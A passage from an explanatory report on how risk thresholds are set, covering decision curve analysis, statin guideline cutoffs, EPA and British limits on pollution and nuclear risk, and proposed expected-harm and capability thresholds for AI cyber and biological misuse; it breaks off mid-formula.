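Lenders also make exceptions to their cutoffs. Open Risk Manual's *Cut-Off Score* distinguishes a hard cutoff, which decides the application, from one that prompts some other action by management. In early 2026, the ABA Banking Journal reported that slightly more banks were reducing than increasing car and other consumer loans to customers below their credit-score thresholds, so these banks had evidently been lending to some of those customers.

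### Net benefit

The loss ratio also lets analysts compare tests, or different cutoffs on the same test. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a method for this, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It starts from the probability at which a person would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers missing a cancer four times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy.

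With $p_t$ for this threshold probability and $n$ for the number of people, the net benefit of a test is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction is $1/L$, so with a loss ratio of 9, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce's formula, which subtracts the losses on false positives from the profits on true positives. Dividing by the profit per true positive leaves only the ratio of loss to profit, which helps in medicine because no one can measure the two separately.

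For the invented test from the start of the report, with 100 dangerous cases among 1,000 and a loss ratio of 9, the net benefits of the cutoffs at 70 and at 50 are

$$\frac{60}{1000} - \frac{45}{1000}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.055 \qquad\qquad \frac{90}{1000} - \frac{180}{1000}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.070$$

The lower cutoff is better by 0.015. That is worth as much as catching 15 more dangerous cases per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. The choice changes with the loss ratio, as this table of net benefits per 1,000 cases shows:

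| Threshold probability | Loss ratio | Act on no one | Cutoff at 70 | Cutoff at 50 | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 60 | 88 | 91 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 55 | 70 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 49 | 45 | −125 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 15 | −90 | −800 |

A decision curve plots these numbers against the threshold probability, with one line for each option. It shows how closely people need to agree about the loss ratio to make a decision. In this example, the cutoff at 50 is the best option for every loss ratio between 4.5 and 72. Two people can therefore agree on this cutoff even if one puts the ratio at 10 and the other at 50. Above 72, the best policy is to treat every case as dangerous, so there is no reason to test.

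Net benefit also depends on the base rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases are dangerous and the loss ratio is still 9, the cutoff at 70 has a net benefit of about 7 per 1,000 and the cutoff at 50 about −4, which is worse than not testing. Action is still worthwhile above a probability of 10%, but a higher score now corresponds to that probability, so an institution that copies a cutoff from a place where the danger is more common will act too often.

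### Statins and the replacement of a risk score

Changing the formula behind a score can have the same effect, as happened in the United States with statins, which lower cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks and strokes. From 2013, guidelines recommended statins to people aged 40 to 75 with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, calculated with the pooled cohort equations. In 2023 an American Heart Association advisory group produced new equations, called PREVENT, from larger and more recent datasets. They include kidney function and leave out race.

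Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the current guideline, describes the two sets of equations as similarly good at ranking people by risk. But PREVENT is much better calibrated, and its estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower for the same patient. A statement from the association had suggested that doctors could use PREVENT within the existing guidelines, which would have meant keeping the 7.5% cutoff.

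In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), Diao, Shi and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing the old risk equations with PREVENT. The number of adults taking statins or advised to take them would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. The 14.3 million people who would lose the recommendation had a median risk of 10.4% under the old equations and 5.3% under PREVENT. Only about 37,000 people would gain a recommendation. U.S. Medicine's *VA Researchers Helped Lead Study on Overestimation of ASCVD Risk* reports a second estimate, that 17.3 million people would lose eligibility. This estimate includes about 4.1 million people already taking statins, whom the 14.3 million figure excludes.

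Diao and colleagues estimate that the lost statin recommendations could, over ten years, lead to 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes and 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, a side effect of statins. So if a case of diabetes is no worse than a heart attack or stroke, the old cutoff was too high for the new equations.

A suitable cutoff for PREVENT requires a small change to the treatment threshold. The probability now refers to a future event. The drug prevents only some of these events, and everyone who takes it is exposed to the side effects. Let $r$ be a person's risk of the event without treatment, $s$ the share of events that the drug prevents, and $h$ the chance that it causes harm. Treating 100 such people prevents $100rs$ events and causes $100h$ harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the break-even risk, which also depends on $w$, how bad one harm is relative to one event:

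$$r = \frac{w\,h}{s}$$

The guideline uses this logic with $w = 1$, as Guideline Central shows. It assumes that a moderate-intensity statin prevents 35% of heart attacks and strokes and causes one case of diabetes per 100 people over ten years. The break-even risk is then 1%/35%, or about 3%. A high-intensity statin prevents 45% but causes one case per 33 people, so its break-even risk is about 7%.

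Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the cutoffs in the 2026 guideline, which the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association issued with other medical societies:

| Ten-year risk by PREVENT | Advice |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable at ages 30–59 if LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or the 30-year risk is at least 10% |
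| 3% to below 5% | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after discussion with the patient |
| 5% to below 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

The 3% figure is no more reliable than its inputs. Someone who considers a heart attack or stroke five times as bad as diabetes would set $w$ at 0.2 and get a break-even risk of about 0.6%. One reason to choose a low $w$ is that, according to the guideline, nearly everyone who develops diabetes on a statin was already close to the diagnosis. The calculation also omits other side effects, the price of the drug and the nuisance of a daily pill, all of which raise the threshold.

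The share of events prevented is also uncertain. Diao and colleagues used 25% in their 2024 study, which gives a break-even risk of 4%. A clinician in MDedge's *Did statin decision making just get harder* estimates it at 20% to 25%, which gives a break-even risk of 4% to 5%. The clinician also calls the older cutoffs of 7.5% and 10% arbitrary.

The old cutoff may nevertheless have worked fairly well. HCPLive (2025) reports that a PREVENT cutoff of 4% selects about as many people as a 7.5% cutoff did with the old equations. If PREVENT is roughly right, doctors who believed they were treating at 7.5% were treating at about 4%, close to the break-even risk under the 25% assumption. The old score's overestimate happened to partly offset a cutoff that was too high, and correcting only the score would have removed that offset.

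Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, separated the effect of the new equations from that of the new cutoffs. The switch to PREVENT removed 10.4 million people from the group for whom the guideline firmly recommends a statin, and lowering the cutoff from 7.5% to 5% put back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. The 10.4 million figure is smaller than the 14.3 million in the earlier study, partly because the new guideline applies PREVENT up to age 79.

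The result is very different if one also counts people for whom a statin is merely "reasonable". The combined total rises from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, mainly because of the 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes another analysis, limited to adults without cardiovascular disease who were not yet taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. The share eligible for consideration rose from 26% to 41%, an increase of nearly 25 million people. The diabetes calculation concerns ten-year risk, so it doesn't cover this expansion. Diao and colleagues couldn't check the 30-year estimates because their survey data did not include 30-year outcomes.

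No new cutoff could have restored the old list of patients, because the two sets of equations rank some people differently. With the cutoff at 5%, 3.5 million fewer men and 0.6 million more women had a firm recommendation. The share of adults with one fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 among white adults. Another 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79 gained a recommendation, although trials have found that statins help less after 75. That makes $s$ smaller and the break-even risk higher, so a single cutoff for all ages is probably too low for this group.

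### Calibration and disagreement about costs

The formula requires a calibrated probability. Suppose a model reports twice the true risk and a doctor treats patients whose reported risk is at least 10%. The doctor is then treating at a true risk of 5%, as though the loss ratio were 19 instead of 9. A score that only ranks cases, such as an AI model's result on a capability test, cannot go into the formula until someone has estimated the probability of harm it implies.

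A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group. In validation data that Diao and colleagues cite, the calibration slope of PREVENT was 1.06 for white adults and 1.26 for Black adults. A slope above 1 means the equations underestimate risk. On a simple reading of those slopes, a Black patient with a stated risk of 4% has a true risk of about 5%, which is high enough for a firm recommendation instead of a discussion. Lenders can check for such errors above their cutoff only by lending to some people they would normally refuse.

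People also have to agree on how harmful each kind of error is, and medicine has no standard procedure for this. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers have tried several ways of determining treatment thresholds without reaching a consensus. The threshold also varies with the patient's condition, because leaving a severely ill patient untreated does more harm, and with how much weight each doctor or patient gives the risks.

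Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether doctors follow the threshold model. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, six written cases. Three concerned a possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and three concerned the risk that acute myeloid leukaemia would return. The researchers varied the ratio of benefit to harm, which sets the threshold:

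| Case | Probability | Threshold | Physicians who would treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, low bleeding risk | 50% | 9% | 100% |
| Embolism, base case | 50% | 25% | 98% |
| Embolism, high bleeding risk | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Leukaemia, low relapse risk | 33% | 33% | 88% |
| Leukaemia, base case | 50% | 67% | 66% |
| Leukaemia, high relapse risk | 75% | 75% | 20% |

Within each disease, fewer physicians chose treatment as the threshold rose, as the model predicts. The embolism cases are clearer evidence because they all gave the probability as 50%. In the leukaemia cases, the physicians had to infer the probability from the description, and 25 of the 41 had never treated the disease.

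The study is less informative about whether physicians treat at the right threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues concluded that the original model explained the decisions less well than one that combines calculation with the regret a doctor expects to feel after a mistake. But in three of the six cases the probability equals the threshold, so treating and not treating are equally good under the original model. The study scored only treatment as agreeing with the model in those cases, so it counted withholding treatment as evidence against the model, even though the model allows either choice.

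In the base case for leukaemia, two-thirds of the physicians chose treatment even though the probability was below the threshold. Many of them may have weighed the outcomes differently from the researchers, who had told them that the benefit of treatment was half the harm. When the physicians rated how much they would regret each kind of mistake, their median ratio was 1, which gives a threshold of 50%.

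Individual physicians differed much more than the medians suggest. In the base case for embolism, the stated ratio of benefit to harm was 3 and the physicians' median was 3.2, but their answers ranged from 0.75 to 49.5. Although the physicians had the same facts about the same patient, their answers implied treatment thresholds ranging from a 57% probability of embolism down to 2%.

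## Fixing a limit on acceptable risk in environmental regulation

A doctor can set a different threshold for each patient, and the patient who might benefit from a treatment also bears its side effects. A pollution regulator has to choose one limit for everyone who lives near a factory, and most of the people who profit from the factory don't breathe its emissions. No single loss ratio describes how errors affect all these people, so regulators have often started by asking instead how much risk one person may impose on another. In the United States, a court and an agency worked out an influential answer in the late 1980s.

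### The vinyl chloride ruling

In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". The safety margin came from engineering, and Thompson, in *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, calls its use in a public health standard novel. An engineer can build a bridge to hold much more than the heaviest expected load because there is some load the bridge can safely carry. But vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes cancer, and the EPA knew of no dose that was certainly harmless. On a strict reading, the law might have required zero emissions and closed the industry.

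In 1976 the EPA instead required plants to cut emissions as far as the best available technology allowed, which was about 95%. It estimated that plants without emission controls caused from less than one to twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. It did not say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In 1977 it proposed a stricter standard, took no final action for more than seven years, and then withdrew the proposal because of cost and the lack of better technology. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing for zero emissions.

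The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). At the hearing, the court asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and the cost of going lower was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Harm at 99 would be almost as certain as at 100, so the agency's method could produce a clearly unsafe limit.

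Judge Robert Bork's opinion therefore required two steps. The EPA must first decide what level of emissions is safe, considering only health. "Safe" does not mean free of risk, since people accept some risk when they drive a car or breathe city air. Bork left the agency to decide which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live", but if it finds no acceptable level, it must set the limit at zero. It may then consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to reduce emissions.

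### The two steps of the benzene rule

The EPA first applied the ruling to benzene, which causes leukaemia. It proposed four ways to judge whether a risk was acceptable. One was to consider all the evidence case by case, which industry largely favoured. The others were fixed limits: one cancer case a year in the whole population, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, or a risk of 1 in a million for that person. Many state agencies, public interest groups and private citizens wanted the 1 in a million limit. The final rule, the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combines parts of all four.

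The first step relies mainly on the maximum individual risk, which is the estimated chance of cancer for someone who spends 24 hours a day for 70 years where the modelled concentration of a chemical around a plant is highest. The EPA presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. It then considers other health information, such as the expected number of cancer cases, how many people face each level of risk, and how strong the evidence is that the chemical harms humans. Based on this information, it can find a higher risk acceptable or a lower risk unacceptable.

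In the second step, the agency tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk of 1 in a million or less, and here it may take account of cost and feasibility. Plants must meet the standard that results from this second step. The EPA reached these decisions for four sources of benzene, with costs in roughly 1988 dollars:

| Source | Highest individual risk after the decision | Expected cancers after the decision | Yearly cost of the next stricter option | Decision |
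|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 300 years | $0.2 million | No new controls |
| Storage tanks | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 25 years | $1.3 million | New controls |
| Coke by-product plants | 2 in 10,000 (down from 7 in 1,000) | 1 in 20 years (down from 2 a year) | $8.8 million | New controls |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000, probably overstated | 1 in 5 years, probably overstated | $75 million | No new controls |

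For storage tanks, the EPA rejected the next stricter option, which would have prevented about one more cancer case per century at a cost of some $130 million per case. The controls it imposed cost about $16 million a year in 1984 dollars and prevented roughly two cases a year, or about $8 million per case. So the second step weighs the two kinds of error against each other, but without a stated loss ratio. Two commenters asked the agency to set a value for each life saved. It declined, saying it could weigh the factors only for each source category separately.

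Two of the four estimates are above 1 in 10,000. The EPA accepted both because it believed the emissions figures were too high. For equipment leaks, it had new evidence that plants were leaking less than it had assumed, but it could not produce a better estimate. The benchmark is thus weaker than it looks, because the agency accepted a nominal risk six times the benchmark when it judged the true risk to be lower.

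### From a concentration to a lifetime risk

Monitors and computer models give a concentration of benzene in the air, and the EPA has to turn this into a chance of cancer. It uses a unit risk, the added lifetime chance of cancer from breathing one microgram of the chemical per cubic metre of air throughout life. *Regulations and Advisories*, a compilation of benzene limits, gives a range of 2.2 to 7.8 in a million. The calculation is a multiplication:

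$$\text{lifetime risk} = \text{concentration} \times \text{unit risk}$$

Suppose the air at the most exposed house contains 5 micrograms per cubic metre. The lifetime risk is then between $5 \times 2.2 = 11$ and $5 \times 7.8 = 39$ in a million. The EPA would presume this risk acceptable because it is below 1 in 10,000, but would still look for affordable ways to reduce it because it is well above 1 in a million. The risk reaches 1 in 10,000 at about 13 micrograms per cubic metre using the upper end of the range, or about 45 using the lower end.

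If 100,000 people breathed this air for 70 years, one would expect between one and four additional cancers. When the EPA was drafting its benzene rules, Environment Reporter gave the average American's lifetime risk of cancer as about 25%, or some 25,000 cancers in a group this size. Chance alone could easily change that total by a hundred or more, which would make the additional cancers undetectable. No one can therefore check the estimate's calibration against outcomes at the concentrations that matter for the limit.

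The evidence that benzene causes leukaemia came from people exposed to it at work. To estimate risk at low exposures from results at high ones, regulators usually assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. Bork warned that this method assigns a risk to even the smallest dose, even without evidence of harm at that dose. For chemicals thought to have a harmless dose, regulators usually divide a dose from animal or human studies by safety factors instead.

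### A limit set by what laboratories can measure

American drinking-water law separates the health question from the enforceable limit more openly. For each contaminant, the EPA sets a goal at a level where it neither knows of nor expects any health risk. It then sets a legal limit as close to that goal as cost and technology allow. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) did this for several PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Farella Braun + Martel's *EPA Announces Enforceable Contaminant Levels for Six PFAS in Drinking Water* lists a goal of zero for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, and a legal limit of 4 parts per trillion for each.

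The limit of 4 parts per trillion was set at the practical quantification level, the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Finalizes New Enforceable National Drinking Water Regulation* (2024). If the limit were 1 part per trillion, regulators could not reliably tell which utilities exceeded it. Water with 3 parts per trillion is therefore legal, but it is not known to be safe. Better instruments could justify a lower limit even if scientists learned nothing new about the harm.

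Utilities have until 26 April 2029 to comply. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to keep both limits but give utilities that request and qualify for an extension until 26 April 2031. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) adds that those with more than 12 parts per trillion would have to reduce exposure in the meantime. The level requiring prompt action from utilities with an extension would therefore be three times the legal limit.

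A second proposal would remove the limits for three other PFAS and for certain mixtures. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026, so the 2024 requirements still stand. Industry and water utilities are also challenging those requirements in court. The federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments on 18 September 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

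### Tolerability bands and the aviation limit

Britain uses two limits, with a band between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, developed the scheme for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, had recommended a public account of the risks, and the HSE published the first version in February 1988. It later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

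A risk is unacceptable above the upper limit and broadly acceptable below the lower one. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Under British law, a company must take a further safety measure unless the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

That test closely resembles the one the EPA used for vinyl chloride in 1976. The important difference is that Britain also sets an upper limit on risk. A British company cannot defend a risk above that limit by showing that it would be expensive to reduce. The EPA's lawyer had no such limit to cite when the court asked about 99 parts per million.

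*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the British figures for a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant. The upper limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower limit is 1 in a million per year. These look like the American benzene figures, but the American ones cover a whole lifetime:

| Limit | As stated | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit | 1 in 10,000 per year | About 700 in 100,000 |
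| British lower limit | 1 in a million per year | About 7 in 100,000 |
| EPA presumption | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 10 in 100,000 |
| EPA goal | 1 in a million per lifetime | 0.1 in 100,000 |

Over a lifetime, the British upper limit allows about 70 times the risk that the EPA presumes acceptable. This is about the same risk as the EPA estimated for the most exposed neighbours of coke by-product plants before the new controls. The comparison is rough, because the British figures are for death and the American ones for getting cancer, and the EPA deliberately uses high estimates. The British rule also requires companies to keep reducing risks well below the upper limit. But someone who copies a limit and overlooks its unit of time can change it by a large factor.

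The American aviation limit, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, uses yet another unit. If a type of aircraft flies 10 million hours a year, a failure that just meets this limit would occur about once a century.

No test programme could run long enough to confirm such a rate, so engineers must calculate it from the failure rates of components. Suppose an aircraft has three independent systems that each fail in 1 of every 1,000 hours, and it crashes only if all three fail in the same hour. The probability of a crash in a given hour is $(1/1{,}000)^3$, or one in a billion. But if a single fault, such as a fuel leak, disables all three systems once in a million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times the limit. Investigators can discover such a mistake after a crash, which makes the aviation limit easier to correct than a limit on a slow carcinogen.

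### What the limits leave out

The EPA's reasons for choosing 1 in 10,000 were weak. It surveyed the risks that people already live with and found lifetime risks of early death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. It noted that its benchmark fell within this range, but so would 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Precedent gave the benchmark better support. It matched many of the agency's earlier decisions, and a commenter cited a review of 132 federal decisions in which regulators had acted on every chemical above that level when a large population was exposed. This shows that the benchmark was consistent with past practice, which may itself have been too strict or too lax.

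A limit on individual risk also ignores how many people face the risk. The EPA's own figures for coke by-product plants after the new controls show how much this matters:

| Lifetime risk | People | Expected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | About 300,000 | 1 in 100 years |
| Below 1 in a million | 70 million | 1 in 25 years |

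About four-fifths of the expected cancers are among people whose individual risk is already below the stricter benchmark. Travis (1988) argued that the acceptable level of risk should depend on the size of the population. The EPA does consider the total number of cases, but it refused to make that number its main test because a small group could then face a very high risk. A regulator could prevent this by limiting both individual risk and total cases. A harder problem is that the total depends on how the regulator groups the plants. An industry that causes 1.6 cancers a year would exceed a limit of one case, but it would pass if the regulator split it into two equal categories.

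Several acceptable risks can also add up to an unacceptable one. In its benzene decision, the EPA excluded benzene from sources it was not regulating, which it considered irrelevant to the standard. It also thought that routinely assessing exposure to several chemicals would be very difficult and possibly impractical. Suppose someone lives near five different kinds of plant, each regulated separately and each adding a risk of 1 in 10,000. Every plant meets the benchmark, but the person's total added risk is 5 in 10,000.

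The 2024 drinking-water rule deals with part of this problem through a hazard index for mixtures of certain PFAS. A utility divides each chemical's measured concentration by a health-based level for that chemical, then adds the results. The total may not exceed 1. Three chemicals, each at 40% of its level, would total 1.2 and break the limit, even though each would be acceptable alone. The agency now proposes to remove this requirement, among others.

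Perhaps the most serious objection is that the estimates rest on cautious assumptions, such as that a person spends 70 years at the most polluted spot outside a factory, which hardly anyone does. If the true risk is a tenth of the estimate, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the estimate is a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the true risk. Such caution may be sensible when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. But it builds a judgement about the loss ratio into a number that looks like a measurement, and an official who compares the estimate with the limit may add another margin without knowing how much caution the estimate already contains.

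Some commenters asked the EPA to publish a range of risk estimates for benzene, including the most plausible one, with a probability for each. The agency replied that the most plausible estimate would not represent the greatest potential risk to a plant's neighbours, and that the data were often too poor to give explicit probabilities. Yet the agency relied on the difference between the cautious estimate and the likely risk when it accepted the estimated risk from equipment leaks. Publishing the range would have let outsiders judge whether that decision was reasonable.

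### Why regulators still use fixed limits

Regulating without an agreed limit also causes problems. Marchant and Brownell (1989) describe in *Vinyl Chloride* how disputes over acceptable risk, and over which factors the EPA could consider, had hampered its regulation of hazardous air pollutants. A limit chosen in advance forces an agency to say whether a risk is acceptable, which the EPA had avoided doing for vinyl chloride. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that such limits make it harder for decision-makers to change what they count as acceptable to suit a particular case. They may still be tempted to adjust the risk estimate, just as a company may be tempted to place a pollution monitor where the air is cleaner.

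Fixed limits are also easier to enforce once a regulator translates them into requirements an inspector can check. An inspector can't observe a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, so the benzene rule requires floating roofs with seals on storage tanks, enclosed equipment at coke by-product plants, and regular inspections for leaks. An owner can find out what a new tank needs before building it, and an inspector can see whether a seal is damaged. The agency decides what risk is acceptable when it writes the rule, and doesn't have to argue the question again at every plant.

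*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers use limits on risk to help choose capability thresholds and safeguards, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In either field, meeting the practical requirement keeps the risk acceptable only if the original estimate was sound. The Clean Air Act now requires EPA to assess the risk that remains after plants have installed the required technology, and to tighten the standards if necessary, as described in the agency's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Organic Hazardous Air Pollutants*.

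## Deriving AI thresholds from expected harm

An AI developer could in principle use either the cost rule that doctors and lenders use or the fixed limit that pollution regulators use. Both require an estimate of expected harm, which is the average harm per year across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For AI misuse, analysts estimate this by multiplying several quantities, most of which nobody has measured.

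### From attackers to expected harm

For one kind of attack, a simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times a \times \Delta p \times h \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups able to attempt the attack, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and $\Delta p$ is how much the model adds to the chance of success. The harm per successful attack is $h$, and $s$ is the share of the harm that remains after safeguards. A fuller version would also count attacks that happen only because the model makes them easier.

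The following values, for a cyberattack on companies, are invented:

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected harm if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 200 | 100–400 | $5–20 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.25–1 | $5–20 million |
| Added chance of success | 1 percentage point | 0.3–3 points | $3–30 million |
| Harm per success | $50 million | $10–250 million | $2–50 million |
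| Share of harm left after safeguards | 20% | 1–100% | $0.5–50 million |

With the central values, the groups make 100 attempts a year and the model adds one success, which would cost $50 million. Safeguards reduce this to $10 million. Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input with the widest range matters most, which in this example is the safeguards. The expected harm would be $7,500 a year if every input were at the low end of its range and $3 billion if every input were at the high end.

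Suppose a regulator limits harm to $100 million a year. The central estimate of harm is far below that, even without safeguards. But if every input except the safeguards were at the high end, the harm would be $600 million a year. The regulator therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the central estimate or to a more pessimistic one.

The cost rule has a similar problem. Suppose stricter safeguards would cut the remaining share from 20% to 5% but cost legitimate users $10 million a year. On the central estimate, the safeguards would prevent $7.5 million of harm, which is less than they cost. But if the pessimistic case has even a 1% chance of being right, they would prevent about $12 million on average, enough to justify the cost.

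### Expert estimates and their range

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has done much of the work of estimating the inputs to such calculations for AI. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI ran the expert study based on the Cybench hacking challenges. SaferAI has since applied its method to nine models of cyberattacks, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate how often each succeeds without AI, choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help, and ask experts to use the test results to estimate each step's chance of success with AI.

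SaferAI's method uses panels of human experts and language models simulating experts to estimate a range for each input. A computer then draws one value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible harms instead of a single number. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a human panel has checked the estimates for only one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

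In the Cybench study, the experts' estimates of the chance of completing one stage with the strongest hypothetical model ranged from 40% to 65%. If three stages were each this uncertain, the chance of completing all of them would vary by a factor of about four. Uncertainty about how many groups would attack and how much damage they would do would widen the range of expected harm further.

### A common minimum threshold for cyberattacks

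In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used this kind of calculation to propose minimum thresholds for all leading AI companies. Companies could still set stricter ones. They argue that when outsiders can't compare companies' thresholds, a company can weaken its own and still claim to be as careful as its rivals.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of national infrastructure. For each kind, they estimate the extra attacks that would result from public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year and 20% more with AI. If 12% of those 16 million extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2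 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion:

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage that makes a single incident catastrophic under California law. The comparison is loose, since their figures are yearly totals made up mostly of small crimes. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce the harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause. Vetting appears to achieve this, but only because the researchers assume that it lets through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 9% from the most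 skilled. They have no measurements to support either number.

The researchers are most confident that the expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, and this conclusion holds under large changes to the inputs. With the lowest estimate of global cybercrime, the expected harm is still $13.6 billion. They also have two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds, 8% from multiplying the success rates of its stages and 60% from a direct test of Mythos Preview. Using the lower estimate would reduce the total by only about $15 billion.

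This stability makes the estimate less useful for setting a capability threshold. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other crimes that need little skill, and the same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the network attack. The estimate is 50 times the limit for a weak model and 68 times for a strong one, so it can't show where between them the threshold should be. Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures.

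They instead base the threshold on that direct test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero while processing at most 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). The token limit has to be fixed because models succeed more often when they can process more tokens. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Higher thresholds would cover finding new software flaws without help and breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish.

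The proposal requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result. But a single success is enough to meet this requirement, however many other attempts fail.

A shared threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still chose to restrict early access to selected partners, though its policy didn't require it.

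### Biological weapons and automated research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not produce a number. The yearly count of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often the full sequence of steps succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical.

The researchers divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement of the agent, formulation, delivery and evasion of controls. All six must succeed, so help with an easy stage adds little to the overall chance of success. If a group already has an 80% chance of planning correctly, perfect advice on planning raises its overall chance by at most a quarter. Raising the chance of success at a difficult stage from 1% to 3% would triple the overall chance. Most current tests cover planning and parts of enhancement, while the practical obstacles are mainly in acquisition, formulation and delivery.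 Those obstacles are weaker where a group has alternatives, because two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of success give a combined chance of 19%.

Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a future threshold that would apply if a model multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two, with the increase coming from the three practical stages. They would use the 90th percentile of the simulated results, which is cautious because the threshold could apply even if most simulations showed a smaller effect. The proposal still lacks a set of expert estimates for those stages, made with a method that several companies accept.

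The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own trials, in which people write plans with and without a model's help. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just under Anthropic's warning level of 2. The samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence interval, and outsiders can't repeat the trial.

For automated AI research, the proposal drops expected harm altogether, because faster progress could worsen many dangers at once. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at five times the earlier trend or more for at least three months. The researchers measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With $C$ for a model's score and $t$ for its release date, the rate of improvement between two models is

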